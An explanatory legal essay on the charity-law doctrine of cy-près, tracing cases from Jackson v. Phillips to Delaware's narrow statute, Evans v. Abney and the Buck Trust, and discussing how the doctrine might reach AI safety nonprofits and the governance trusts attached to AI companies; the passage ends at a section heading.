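# Cy-près and AI safety organisations: redirecting charitable assets when a mission cannot be achieved

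## What cy-près is and which organisations it could reach

Cy-près (roughly "see-pray", spelled "cy pres" in American statutes) is a rule of charity law. When trustees can no longer carry out the purpose of a charitable gift, the rule lets a court direct the property to a similar purpose, so that it stays in charitable use instead of returning to the donor or the donor's family. Most of the cases concern churches, schools, orphanages and hospitals. The rule matters for artificial intelligence because nonprofits now hold money for AI safety, the work of reducing the dangers of advanced AI, and two of them hold power over companies that build the most capable models. No known court decision applies cy-près to an AI organisation, so any account of how it would work there has to start from older cases.

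### Jackson v. Phillips

One of the clearest cases is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867). Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to a board of trustees that included the leading anti-slavery campaigners William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips. They were to spend it on books, newspapers, speeches and lectures that would "create a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery". He left the same board $2,000 for the benefit of fugitive slaves. He left another $5,000 to Phillips, Lucy Stone and Susan B. Anthony to win laws giving women the vote and the other civil rights that men had. Much of the rest of his estate was to pass to the anti-slavery and women's rights boards as his children and grandchildren died.

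Jackson's executor asked the court whether these gifts were valid, and some of the heirs argued that they were not. The judges heard the case in 1863 and again in 1865. While they were still considering it, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, and in March 1866 they heard a third argument on how abolition affected the gifts. The heirs could now argue that the money should go to the family because the slaves Jackson had wanted freed were already free.

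The court disagreed and held that both anti-slavery funds were still charitable property. It sent the question of their use to a master in chancery, a court officer who hears the parties and drafts a plan, or "scheme". Four of the seven acting trustees wanted to give part of the larger fund to the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a New York weekly. The master found that the paper had a circulation of no more than 3,000 and would do very little for people who were already free. He recommended the New England branch of the American Freedmen's Union Commission, which ran schools for former slaves across the South. He reasoned that educating freed people came nearest to freeing them, and the court accepted this. The remaining $1,049.90 of the fugitives' fund went to poor people of African descent in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

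Four of the trustees never accepted the result. They wanted to spend no more than $5,000 on the schools and the rest on winning the vote for Black Americans, which they believed Jackson would have preferred. In *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869), Chief Justice Chapman answered that the earlier decree bound them, and that a suffrage campaign was in any case political and so not charitable. The four said they would rather lose their posts than carry out the decree, and the court removed them.

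The court in *Jackson v. Phillips* did not apply cy-près to the gift for women's rights because it held that the gift was not charitable. Justice Gray defined a charity as a gift for an indefinite number of people, consistent with existing law, that brings them education or religion, relieves disease or suffering, helps them to establish themselves in life, or pays for public works and so lightens the burdens of government. A gift whose express purpose was to change the law fell outside that definition. Gray wrote that citizens were free to campaign for new laws, but that judges had to administer the laws they had and could not give special protection to a fund for altering them. The court upheld the anti-slavery gift because it read "public sentiment" as moral education, which might lead owners to free their slaves voluntarily. The distinction is thin, since Jackson had listed books and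 lectures among the means for both causes. Many American courts have since relaxed it and accept charities that seek legal change by lawful means, though English courts still refuse charitable status to a body whose main purpose is political.

The women's rights gift was void because it was not charitable and named no specific beneficiaries, so the share of the estate that Jackson had set aside for it went to his heirs. One of them, his daughter Eliza Eddy, later left an equivalent sum outright to Stone and Anthony. She asked them to use it for the women's cause but said that no court could make them do so. In *Bacon v. Ransom* (1885), Justice Devens upheld her gift because she had created no trust and the two women could do as they liked with their own property.

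### The questions a court asks

Writers set out the test in slightly different ways. A casebook chapter, CALI's *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts*, has courts ask whether trustees can still fulfil the original purpose, whether the donor had a general charitable purpose in mind, and whether the proposed change would serve it. A law review article, *Confounding Interests* (2024), starts one step earlier, with the requirement of a valid charitable trust. Put together, they give four questions:

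1. Is the purpose charitable?
2. Has it failed?
3. Did the donor care about the wider cause, or only about this one project?
4. What is the nearest workable substitute?

The order matters because the wrong answer to any of the first three questions ends the inquiry before anyone discusses a new use for the money.

A generous purpose is not always charitable in law. In a Texas case reprinted by CALI, Charles Walker left land to start a fund that would grow at compound interest until it could give every American adult a million dollars, which he estimated would take about 346 years. The state's attorney general, who enforces charitable purposes on the public's behalf, asked the courts to save the plan through cy-près. An appeal court refused, holding that making individuals richer without regard to need does not benefit the community in the sense that charity law requires. Research and public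 education about the risks of AI should pass this test easily, since the advancement of education is a standard charitable purpose.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court set a strict test for when a purpose has failed. It said that judges may not alter a donor's directions for reasons of policy or convenience while trustees can still follow them, so a better use for the money does not justify moving it. Modern statutes have widened the grounds somewhat to include purposes that have become wasteful. A purpose can also fail because it has been achieved. The court relied on the example of an English hospital that Queen Elizabeth had founded for forty lepers. After leprosy had almost disappeared, the hospital became a general infirmary that gave preference to any lepers who came. The court found the closest parallel in the will of Lady Mico, who in 1670 left a thousand pounds "to redeem poor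 slaves". By the time Parliament abolished slavery in the British colonies, the fund had grown a hundredfold, and the English court spent it on schools for the people Parliament had freed.

Whether the donor meant to support a wider cause is usually the hardest question, because the donor is often dead and seldom thought about it. Lawyers call this wider purpose a general charitable intent. The heirs in *Jackson* argued that Jackson had none and wanted only to end slavery. The court disagreed, pointing to the details of his will. Jackson had set up a board that could fill its own vacancies, hoped it would become permanent, and invited other friends of the slave to add gifts. He set no end date for its work, whereas he wanted the women's rights board to last until women had equal rights with men. An English case that the court discussed reached the opposite result. A testator had left money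 to continue *The Voice of Humanity*, a magazine on the protection of animals, which had already stopped appearing when he made his will. The judge held that he had meant to support the magazine and not its principles, so the gift lapsed. The judge added that he would have carried out the general intention if the magazine had still been published at the date of the will and closed later. Courts are much slower to release property once a charity has received it.

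If the inquiry reaches the question of a substitute purpose, the court chooses one and the trustees carry it out. Where the original purpose can still be achieved but the donor's instructions for pursuing it no longer work, a court can change the instructions alone, a power known as deviation. Ryan (2023), in *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine*, notes that the two powers are often confused, even though only cy-près changes the purpose itself.

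### Why charitable property can last for ever

Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, property in an ordinary private trust must be free of the trust within twenty-one years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. Charitable trusts are exempt from this rule. They may also let their trustees choose the recipients, whereas a private trust must identify its beneficiaries. These privileges come with public supervision. Jackson had written that his trustees should be free of "any responsibility to any one". The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court declared those words void because no donor can claim the permanence of a charity while depriving the public of its safeguards.

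Permanence also makes it likely that a purpose will eventually fail. The court reasoned that without a broad power to adjust, many charities would collapse because of unforeseeable changes, and their money would pass to increasingly remote heirs. Most donors want permanence. *The Secret Economy of Charitable Giving* (Tait, 2015) cites a 2004 survey in which 69% of foundations expected to continue forever and 9% did not. It also quotes the Uniform Trust Code, a model law adopted by most American states, under which property does not revert to the donor or the donor's successors when a charitable purpose fails.

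The usual justification for cy-près is that the donor has already given the property away. Tait goes further and argues that donors get a return on their gifts, in tax relief, social standing and personal satisfaction, so their control should weaken over time. Nineteenth-century American judges tended to disagree. Some saw redirecting a gift without the donor's consent as akin to confiscation, and one theory that Ryan discusses is that judges enforced the exact terms so that future donors would feel safe in giving. Under present law, a donor can still include a gift over, a clause naming who receives the property if the first purpose fails, and courts will normally follow it instead of applying cy-près. Ryan's study of published American opinions up to 2019 found that such clauses made cy-près harder to use.

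### Where the rule came from

The name is usually traced to the Norman French *cy près comme possible*, "as near as possible", although Chasin, in *Modernizing Class Action Cy Pres Through Democratic Inputs* (2015), gives another derivation, from *si près*, "so near". The idea is older than the phrase. A Roman donor left money to a city for yearly games in his memory, which the law then forbade. The jurist Modestinus thought it unjust for the heirs to take the money, and told them to work out with the city's leading men a lawful way to preserve his memory. In medieval England, people gave to charity partly to save their souls, and it seemed wrong for a donor to lose that benefit because of an unforeseen obstacle.

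English law then developed two powers called cy-près. The Court of Chancery, which supervised trusts, tried to follow the donor's intention. The Crown had a separate power over gifts for illegal purposes and gifts to "charity" in general with no trustee, and it could use that power without regard to the donor's wishes. The notorious example is *Da Costa v. De Pas* (1754), in which a Jewish donor had left money for an assembly to read Jewish law. The courts of the time would not support that purpose, and the money went to Christian instruction at a foundling hospital. The lord chancellor exercised both powers, and the old reports often do not show which one he was using.

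American judges who read these cases mostly rejected the whole doctrine. According to Ryan, they also misunderstood its source. Several states repealed English statutes after the Revolution, among them the Statute of Charitable Uses of 1601, and in 1819 the US Supreme Court held that Virginia's courts could not enforce charitable trusts without it. The Supreme Court abandoned that view in 1844, but it lingered in the states. Part of the importance of *Jackson* is that the Massachusetts judges pulled the two powers apart. The Crown's power, they said, was no business of a court and could hardly exist in a republic. The power to carry out a donor's intention as nearly as possible was ordinary supervision of trusts, and older than the 1601 statute. Other states took their time. Ryan reports that twenty-one jurisdictions expressly applied cy-près for the first time between 1900 and 1950, and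 Chasin that forty-six states and the District of Columbia have since written it into statute. (Since 1974 American courts have also used the name in class-action settlements for something different, the payment of damages that cannot practicably reach the injured people to a body that may benefit them indirectly.)

One part of the Crown's role survived in America. The public is too indefinite a group to sue for itself, so the attorney general brings charitable matters before a court on its behalf. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court noted that this power does not allow the attorney general to decide those matters.

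### Four legal forms

Jackson set up trusts, but most AI safety organisations are not trusts. How far cy-près can reach them depends on their legal form. The forms differ in who owns the property, who decides how to use it, and who can go to court if the people in charge ignore the purpose.

| Form | Who owns | Who decides | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust | Trustees hold the title, but may use the property only for the stated charitable purpose | The trustees | Mainly the attorney general |
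| Nonprofit corporation | The corporation itself, which has no shareholders | A board of directors | Mainly the attorney general |
| Purpose trust (non-charitable) | Trustees hold the title, for a stated aim and not for named people | The trustees | Whoever the trust document or a statute appoints |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | The company owns its assets, and shareholders own the company | Directors, who must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns | Shareholders |

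Courts used to strike down non-charitable purpose trusts because nobody had standing to enforce them, and Jackson's gift for women's rights failed partly for that reason. Delaware and some other places now allow these trusts by statute.

Cy-près applies most directly to charitable trusts. Tait explains that it also covers restricted gifts held by nonprofit corporations, such as a grant that the recipient may spend only on one named research programme. Whether it governs the rest of a nonprofit corporation's assets is less settled. It does not cover a PBC's own assets, because the company belongs to its shareholders. If a charity owns shares in a PBC, however, those shares are charitable property.

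A typical AI safety nonprofit, such as a grant-funded research institute, is a nonprofit corporation. So is the OpenAI Foundation, whose assets include special shares that let it appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware purpose trust with special rights to elect directors of Anthropic, also a PBC. Cy-près in its ordinary form would apply to the Trust only if a court found its purpose to be charitable.

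## When the law treats a charitable purpose as failed

Before a court can redirect charitable property to a new use, someone has to show that the old use has failed. This was easy in *Jackson v. Phillips*, because the Thirteenth Amendment had ended slavery. Most cases are harder because trustees can usually still spend the money as the donor directed, but doing so has become expensive, achieves little, or achieves less than some other use would. Lawmakers have set different thresholds for failure, and Delaware, under whose law both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust were created, has an unusual one.

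### Four grounds for failure

The most widely used American test is section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code. Tait reports that thirty-one states and the District of Columbia had adopted it by 2015. The *Cy pres* section of the Vermont Statutes, a typical version, lets a court redirect the property if a charitable purpose "becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful".

Most unlawful purposes are discriminatory. Earlier donors often limited scholarships or schools to one race, religion or sex, and courts later refused to enforce those limits. Tait cites a survey of forty such disputes, which found that judges tried to save the trust through cy-près in twenty-nine. In 1990, New Hampshire's highest court ruled on a scholarship fund for Protestant boys. It refused to preserve the restriction by removing the fund from public control, and held that the state's cy-près statute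 required judges to reform the illegal purpose itself.

A charitable purpose is impossible to achieve when its object no longer exists. Gary's *Restricted Charitable Gifts* gives the example of a fund to cure the Zika virus after scientists have found the cure. The object can also be an institution. Tait's *Keeping Promises and Meeting Needs* (2018) describes a New York case involving a gift to a hospital that had stopped operating as one, changed its name and turned to promoting health and well-being. In 2013 the court awarded the gift to the organisation that had taken over the hospital's services.

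A purpose is impracticable when trustees could pursue it in theory, but only at an unreasonable cost or with little result. A donor in Hawaii gave the Hawaiian Humane Society land for an educational preserve for plants and animals. The state found most of it unsuitable for a public park, and every plan for using it proved physically or economically unworkable. The society then arranged to exchange a small usable part with the state, sell the rest to a private buyer and spend the proceeds on environmental programmes. In 2011 an appeal court held that cy-près could apply to land that turned out unfit for the donor's purpose.

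The last ground, waste, concerns funds that have outgrown their purpose. Tait suggests that the trust behind the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania might qualify. In 2000 the school had 1,163 pupils, who already received free board, clothes, books and bicycles, and the trust had almost $800 million in accumulated income. Professional Notes (2024), a guide to cy-près from the New York Community Trust, notes that New York included waste in its statute for nonprofit corporations but not in its statute for trusts. A charity's legal form can therefore determine whether a huge surplus counts as failure in New York.

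The code leaves all four words undefined. Lawyers look for guidance in section 67 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that judges often follow but need not. Its commentary, which Tait quotes, allows cy-près where trustees could still carry out the purpose but would not achieve the donor's charitable aim, or "would not do so in a reasonable way". The commentary is stricter about waste, requiring that the fund far exceed what the purpose needs, and not merely that the money could be put to better use.

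English law allows cy-près more readily. Under section 62 of the Charities Act 2011, a purpose qualifies if the trustees have achieved it as far as they can, or if they cannot carry it out according to the donor's directions and the spirit of the gift. It also qualifies if it uses only part of the property, if other bodies now provide for it adequately, or if it has ceased to be "a suitable and effective method of using the property". On that last ground, the decision-maker considers the spirit of the gift and present social and economic conditions. English trustees can therefore argue from effectiveness in a way the Restatement does not allow. They also have a duty to seek a change when the statute permits and requires one, whereas American trustees who don't seek one are usually safe as long as they follow the donor's terms.

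### Delaware's narrower test

Delaware's rule was at first close to the American mainstream. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 35, Part IV, Title 12* (1979) added section 3541 to the state's trust law. The section directed the Court of Chancery, which hears trust and company disputes, to redirect a charitable trust whose purpose had become "indefinite or impossible or impractical of fulfillment", unless the trust document provided otherwise. The legislators said they were only codifying the existing common law.

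The narrower test took effect on 30 June 2003, when the governor approved the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act Amending Title 12 of the Delaware Code Relating to Trusts*. The act rewrote a neighbouring provision, section 3303, to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of disposition". The new section 3303(b) overrode any conflicting rule in section 3541. It allowed a court to change a charitable trust's purpose only if the purpose had become unlawful under the state or federal constitution, or if the trust no longer served any aim the act recognised, whether religious, charitable, scientific, literary or educational. The act applied to trusts whenever they were created, including those set up under the 1979 wording.

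Legislators later amended section 3541 to match. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) contains the same two grounds, extends them to noncharitable trusts, and omits the words "impossible" and "impractical". The Delaware Code (2026) has the same test, and the state's most recent trust reform, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* of August 2025, did not amend the section. The text now in force does not mention waste, although Tait, relying on an earlier treatise, lists Delaware among the states whose statutes cover wasteful purposes.

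The change makes it much harder to argue from impracticability. Suppose a Delaware trust pays for safety tests on one type of AI system, and the tests now cost ten times as much as a newer method that works better. Under the 1979 wording, the trustees could have argued that the purpose had become impractical. Under the present wording, the court has no power to change the trust, because it still serves a scientific purpose, even if badly and at great expense. Difficulty now matters only as evidence that the trust no longer serves any purpose at all. The trustees can argue this if, for example, nobody builds that type of system any more and they have nothing to test.

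Section 3541 also treats illegality narrowly. It covers only a purpose that becomes unlawful under the state or federal constitution, while section 413 covers one that becomes unlawful for any reason. If an ordinary statute or regulation banned a trust's work, trustees relying on section 3541 would have to show that the ban left the trust with no purpose to serve.

Delaware also gives more weight to what the donor wrote about failure. In Vermont, a clause that would send the property to a noncharitable recipient overrides cy-près only if fewer than twenty-one years have passed since the trust began, or if the property returns to a living donor. In Delaware, such a clause prevails no matter when it takes effect. The only other way to change the purpose is by consent while the trust's creator is alive. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Titles 12,25 and 30 of the Delaware Code*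 requires written consent or non-objection from every creator of the trust, every serving fiduciary and every beneficiary.

The rules above concern trusts. Delaware has a separate model law for funds that charities hold as institutions, the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which the Delaware General Assembly adopted in *An Act to Amend Title 12 of the Delaware Code*. Section 6(c) of the model law, which Tait quotes, keeps the four familiar grounds, including impracticability and waste. A donor who gives a Delaware nonprofit corporation money for one research programme may therefore have less lasting control than one who sets up a Delaware trust for the same programme.

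### The convalescent hospital at Pelleport

In *In re Estate of Eugene du Pont*, Chancellor Allen (1994) of the Court of Chancery applied the 1979 wording to a hospital whose owner had closed it. In 1951 Eugene du Pont and his relatives gave a Wilmington hospital association nearly ten acres called Pelleport, where his mother had lived, for a convalescent hospital in his parents' memory. He then promised the association shares in the family company to pay for the building. Under the agreements, the hospital would serve convalescents as far and for as long as the association's board thought "practicable and desirable".

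Du Pont died in 1954, and his will added two funds. The first was a permanent endowment, with half its income to lower patients' room charges and half to help run the hospital. The second was a building fund, which was to grow for ten years and could then pay for new buildings at Pelleport or for upkeep. By September 1993 the endowment was worth about $5.5 million and the building fund $6.9 million.

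The hospital ran for almost forty years, but its patients changed. Medicare, the federal health programme for the elderly, began to pay hospitals a flat fee for each course of treatment, which gave them a reason to discharge patients sooner. Pelleport received sicker patients, and by 1992 nearly all of them used wheelchairs, but the bathroom doors were too narrow. The hospital had one or two cardiac arrests a month but no resuscitation team, so staff called an ambulance and waited ten to fifteen minutes. Patients had to travel to Wilmington Hospital for x-rays.

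An architect's study in 1987 estimated that construction to modernise the site would cost $5.9 million to $7.8 million. Engineering and legal fees brought the total to between $8 million and $10 million. Fitting out 46 beds at Wilmington Hospital would cost $5.5 million, and managers expected a 9.4% return over five years, helped by higher Medicare payments. They moved the patients there in July 1992.

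The Medical Center of Delaware, which had inherited the hospital and both funds, then asked a court to let it spend the endowment's income on rehabilitation at Wilmington Hospital and the building fund on adapting Pelleport to a use it had not yet chosen. Delaware's attorney general and the donor's son opposed the request, arguing that the centre had not shown renovation to be impracticable with the resources it had, and that its real motive was profit. They accepted that a hospital may worry about its finances but denied that this justified overriding a donor's specific wishes. They argued that du Pont had wanted a convalescent home on his mother's land and that, if no such home was possible, the money should pass under the rest of his will.

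Allen accepted the factual part of this. Given the size of the funds and the estimated cost of the work, he could not find that running Pelleport had become impracticable. The centre had moved because another option looked better. (The building fund alone could have met most of the 1987 estimate, although only the income of the endowment was available to spend.)

He nevertheless held that the purpose had failed. The agreements of 1951 and 1953 had left the association free to stop treating convalescents at Pelleport, and its successor had done so. In his reading, du Pont had created the two funds as an inducement to keep the hospital open, because he could not compel it. Once the hospital had closed, nobody could spend the money as du Pont had directed. That satisfied the first condition for cy-près, whether or not the closure had been necessary, and the board's interest in efficiency did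 not count against it.

The centre still lost, because Allen thought that paying for a department in Wilmington Hospital did not come close to du Pont's central aim. He believed du Pont had wanted a "living monument" to his family, on that land, which would benefit the county, and he doubted that convalescent care itself had been the main motive. He could not assess the request about the building fund, because the centre had named no use to compare with the original. He concluded that both funds should stay connected with Pelleport, but that the court could reconsider if every use of the site proved impossible.

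The outcome on failure depended on an unusual freedom that the old agreements reserved to the Medical Center's board. Without it, the Medical Center would have had to prove impracticability on evidence that the judge had found insufficient. The present section 3541 might well lead to the same result, because a trust to support a hospital that has lawfully closed can no longer do what its donor asked. But the evidence about doorways, ambulances and building costs would now matter even less than it did in 1994.

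### The Buck Trust and the argument from effectiveness

The fullest American hearing of the argument that a charity's money would do more good elsewhere took place in California. When Beryl Buck died in 1975, she left a trust to care for the needy of Marin County, north of San Francisco, and to support other charitable, religious or educational work there. The trust held oil shares worth about $10 million. Four years later Shell bought the oil company, and the trust's assets rose to almost $300 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, now had to spend it all in one of the richest counties in the country.

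In 1984 the foundation's distribution committee resolved that this was "impracticable and inexpedient", and the foundation asked a court for permission to spend part of the income in the four other Bay Area counties it served. It argued that nobody had foreseen the rise in value and that spending so much in Marin was inefficient. Its opponents answered that Buck had meant the money for Marin whatever it was worth. They blamed any inefficiency on the foundation, which they said had conflicts of interest and had run the trust badly. According to a contemporary account that Tait quotes, critics called the petition a threat to philanthropy, capitalism and God. The trial lasted six months and produced nearly 15,000 pages of transcript.

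In August 1986 the court refused the foundation's request because the foundation had not shown that spending the income in Marin was illegal, impossible or impracticable. It added that "neither inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy constitutes impracticability". The following year the court directed money to three large projects in the county, including a centre for research on ageing, and appointed an official to monitor them. The projects further weakened the foundation's case, since Marin could evidently absorb the money. They also made the refusal less restrictive in practice, because research done in Marin can help people elsewhere.

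The ruling came from a trial court and binds no other court, but it had a large effect on legislation. Tait traces the word "wasteful" in the Uniform Trust Code, added in 2000, to dissatisfaction with the case. It is less clear whether the new word would have changed the outcome. The trust had far more money than Buck could have imagined, so the foundation could have made a serious argument based on the surplus. But the Restatement's commentary excludes the claim the foundation cared about most, that the same dollar would help more people outside the county.

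The foundation in the Buck case and the Medical Center in the du Pont case had each found what it considered a better use for the money, but neither could persuade a judge that this alone meant the charitable purpose had failed. The Medical Center did have the right to close the hospital, whereas the foundation had to keep serving Marin. A charity that holds money for one branch of AI safety research would be making the foundation's argument if it asked to redirect the money because it had come to believe another branch was more promising.

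### Changing the means: the Barnes Foundation

Trustees who cannot prove failure can instead ask a court for deviation, which changes the donor's instructions but not the trust's purposes. Under the Restatement, a court may alter the terms on which trustees run a trust or distribute its money if, because of circumstances the donor did not anticipate, the change will further those purposes. The trustees do not have to show that anything has become impossible.

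The best-known example is the art collection of Albert Barnes, a physician. He put about two thousand works, including major French Impressionist paintings, into an educational foundation at Lower Merion, outside Philadelphia. He prohibited sales and loans, and ordered that the paintings stay exactly where they hung after he and his wife died. By 2003, litigation and the cost of looking after the collection had put the foundation in financial difficulty. The Pew Charitable Trusts and the Lenfest Foundation offered $150 million on condition that the gallery move into the city.

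A Pennsylvania court approved the Barnes Foundation's move in 2004. The judge held that the location "was not sacrosanct" and that moving was the least drastic change that would achieve what Barnes wanted. He did not discuss cy-près. The trustees had stressed that the foundation would remain an educational institution, so on their account its purpose was intact. Lower Merion's commissioners disagreed and called the move a direct contravention of Barnes's intent. The new building, which opened in 2012, reproduced the proportions of the old rooms and the arrangement of the pictures.

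This ruling is hard to reconcile with the du Pont ruling. The Delaware judge treated the land as close to the gift's main purpose, while the Pennsylvania judge treated it as a detail. The choice of doctrine explains some of the difference, and the wording of the two gifts may too. Tait cites the legal scholar Alex Johnson, who argues that courts can more or less decide a case in advance by calling a term administrative, which triggers the lenient rule, or substantive, which triggers the strict one. Johnson would merge the two rules.

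Delaware's statute makes that choice more important. Section 3541 restricts changes that "alter or eliminate" a trust's purpose, but its wording does not cover changes to how trustees pursue that purpose. Because Delaware rarely allows a purpose to be changed on the ground that it has become impracticable, trustees there have a strong incentive to describe the purpose broadly and present any change they want as a change of method.

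### The dispute over "impracticable"

Outside Delaware, most contested cases depend on whether a purpose has become impracticable, and Tait argues that the word has no settled meaning. A committee of the American Bar Association found in 1973 that its meaning varied widely. The Iowa Supreme Court conceded in 2007 that it had no precise definition, then applied it broadly. A donor had left money for a garden and fountain in a city centre, and the city wanted the site for a redevelopment with a beach, a lodge and a water park. The court held that keeping the garden there was impracticable because its location would limit the potential of the larger project, reasoning that the judge in the Buck case would probably have rejected.

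A judge in Washington, D.C. faced the same lack of guidance in 2014. The trustees of the Corcoran Gallery, which had run deficits for most of the previous thirteen years, wanted to give its art college to George Washington University and most of its art to the National Gallery. The Corcoran had net assets of more than $73 million, but only $4 million of that was unrestricted. The judge could find no case that defined "impracticable" for cy-près, so he borrowed a definition from contract law, which required the trustees to show that carrying on would be unreasonably difficult and not viable. Opponents proposed selling some of the collection's 17,000 works and raising more money. The judge approved the trustees' plan, reasoning that other museums would penalise the gallery for using art sales to cover running costs and that a fundraising campaign would take years.

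The courts, however, refused a request from Girard College in Philadelphia, which Stephen Girard had founded as a boarding school for poor orphans. Its board forecast that the school's main fund would run out within twenty-five years, and asked to suspend boarding and teach only the first eight grades. In 2016 an appeal court upheld the refusal, noting that the school could pay for the coming year and that the board had not claimed its difficulties were permanent. Tait objects that the court confused "impracticable" with "impossible" and should have asked whether the school could survive in the long term, as its founder intended.

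Tait objects that these decisions reward charities for waiting. The Corcoran won because it was close to collapse, and Girard lost because it had asked early. While charities wait, restricted money sits idle and donors, some of them long dead, in effect govern the institution. Tait proposes that serious and lasting financial hardship should count as impracticability well before insolvency. Using a test taken from property law, she would also let courts loosen a restriction if the charity rarely used the fund or got no reasonable return from it. A university that seldom found speakers for a lecture fund in a very narrow field could then spend the money on research in that field. Judges would presume that trustees were acting in the institution's interest.

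That presumption is the weakest part of the proposal. Trustees or directors usually request the change, and they may have their own reasons for doing so, as objectors argued in both the du Pont and Buck cases. A federal appeal court held in 1960 that a charity cannot prove impracticability "merely because it suits its own convenience". A strict test forces trustees to produce evidence and gives them a reason to try harder at the original task before abandoning it. It also protects donors, because almost any fund could do more good elsewhere, and if effectiveness were enough, no restricted gift would be secure for long. Lopez, in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, regards section 413 as the most important revision of the courts' power since the nineteenth century, and thinks it already leans too far towards the public interest.

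The near-closure of Sweet Briar College in Virginia gives some support to each side. In March 2015 its board announced that the women's college would close that summer because it could not attract enough students at a price that covered its costs. Only a quarter of its endowment of about $85 million was unrestricted. Former students sued, raised money and kept the college open, which suggests that a board's predictions of failure should be examined closely. But the settlement also depended on the state's attorney general agreeing to lift the restrictions on $16 million of the endowment. Tait doubts that a court would have done the same, because the college still looked too wealthy on paper to be failing.

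## How a court chooses the substitute purpose

When a charitable trust's purpose fails, courts in states that follow the older common law can redirect the property only if they find that the donor had a general charitable intent, meaning that the donor cared about the wider cause. Without that finding, the trust ends and the property usually returns to the donor's estate.

### Proving a general charitable intent

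At common law, the party asking for cy-près must prove the donor's general intent. Lopez traces this burden to English cases of the late eighteenth century. The first Restatement of Trusts adopted it in 1935, and the second kept it in 1959. Judges usually have little direct evidence of intent, so they rely on signs such as how much of the estate went to charity, how close the donor was to the named recipient, and whether the will contains a gift over.

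Lopez argues that these signs can support almost any conclusion, citing a 1972 Michigan case. John Rood had left a trust, later worth about $452,000, for schools that taught political science the way he wanted. His instructions took up eleven of the fifteen pages of his will and named the books teachers should use. By the time of the case, the books were out of date and his views had fallen out of favour. His heirs argued that his intent was specific. The appeal court disagreed, because most of his estate had gone to charity and he had not provided for its return to the family. It suggested four replacements, one of them a course comparing conservative and liberal political science.

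Courts also differ over what evidence they may consider. In a dispute over a Massachusetts bequest, an appeal court relied on evidence from outside the trust document. The state's Attorney General and the opposing party both sought further review, warning that the decision could discourage people from leaving money to charity.

The Uniform Trust Code reverses the burden of proof. Section 413 does not list general charitable intent among its conditions, and Lopez reads the official comment to mean that courts should presume it. Anyone who opposes cy-près must then prove that the donor cared only about the named project. The drafters reasoned that most donors would rather their money went to another charity than back to their families.

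Pennsylvania had already gone further in 1947, when a statute allowed cy-près whether the donor's intent was general or specific. Delaware has a strict test for what counts as failure, but its section 3541 also applies whether the purpose is specific or general. A donor's relatives therefore cannot block cy-près in Delaware merely by showing that the donor had a single project in mind. They need a clause in the trust document that favours them.

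### A segregated park in Georgia

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Evans v. Abney* (1970) shows how much can depend on the donor's intent. In his 1911 will, US Senator Augustus Bacon left land in trust to his home city of Macon, Georgia, for a park that only white people could use. The city kept the park segregated for years, then began admitting Black residents because it believed a public body could not lawfully exclude them. Members of the park's board sued to replace the city as trustee. In 1966 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution barred segregation in the park, whoever held title to it.

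Bacon's purpose was now unlawful. Black residents of Macon and Georgia's attorney general asked the state courts to save the park by striking out the racial restriction. The courts refused because Georgia's cy-près law required a general intention, and Bacon had written that the land should "under no circumstances" serve any other use. He had also said that the two races should never share recreation grounds. The trial judge concluded that segregation was an essential part of the plan. The trust therefore failed, and because the will named nobody else to take the land, it went to Bacon's heirs under Georgia law.

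The Supreme Court upheld this result. Justice Black wrote that the meaning of a will was a matter for state courts, and that Georgia's judges had applied neutral rules without racial motive. He called the loss of such trusts "part of the price we pay" for letting people control their property after death.

Justice Dougas dissented, arguing that giving the land to the heirs departed from Bacon's wishes at least as much as integrating the park would. The heirs could not lawfully keep Black customers out of a restaurant or theatre built there, whereas a shared park would at least preserve the public use Bacon had wanted. Justice Brennan objected that the Constitution did not allow a state to close a public park just to avoid integrating it. The city had spent some $46,000 to acquire the land early, and federal workers had turned it from a wilderness into a park.

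Douglas compared the possible outcomes to see which came nearest to Bacon's plan. Georgia's courts never made that comparison, because their finding on intent had already decided the case. Under section 413 the heirs would have faced a harder task, since Bacon's will contained no clause in their favour. They could still have tried to rebut the presumption of general intent, and few donors have left such clear evidence against it.

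### Naming the next recipient in advance

A donor can avoid much of this uncertainty with a gift over, a clause that names a second recipient in case the first gift fails. Many courts treat such a clause as evidence of specific intent, because it suggests the donor had a particular second plan. Maryland's highest court drew the opposite conclusion in 2002. A donor had left money to the Home for Incurables in Baltimore for a building for white patients who needed physical rehabilitation. If this was "not acceptable", the money was to go to the University of Maryland's hospital. The court removed the racial restriction and let the Home keep the money, reasoning that naming a second charity confirmed the donor's general charitable intent.

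Lopez thinks this ruling defied the will, since the donor had provided for exactly this situation. The legal scholar John Eason, quoted in Gary's *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, defends it because following the clause would have affirmed the donor's "racial mandate". The hospital would have received the money only because the Home could not discriminate. Lopez's objection has more force where the original condition is merely outdated. He lists several ways courts have avoided gifts over in such cases, including reading the first gift very broadly or treating the change as administrative.

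The twenty-one-year limit in Vermont's statute comes from section 413(b) of the code. It restricts only clauses that give the property to private recipients. It does not affect gifts over to another charity, because those keep the property in charitable use. Suppose a trust created in 2000 pays for a research institute and leaves the money to the donor's grandchildren if the institute closes. The grandchildren receive the money if it closes in 2015, but if it closes in 2025, the court can disregard the clause and choose another charity.

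Some jurisdictions have changed this limit. Maine's version of section 413 allows fifty years. The District of Columbia's version leaves out subsection (b) and lets the terms of the trust prevail, with no time limit. One argument for a limit is the cost of tracing heirs, which rises as each generation adds more of them.

### How close the new purpose must be

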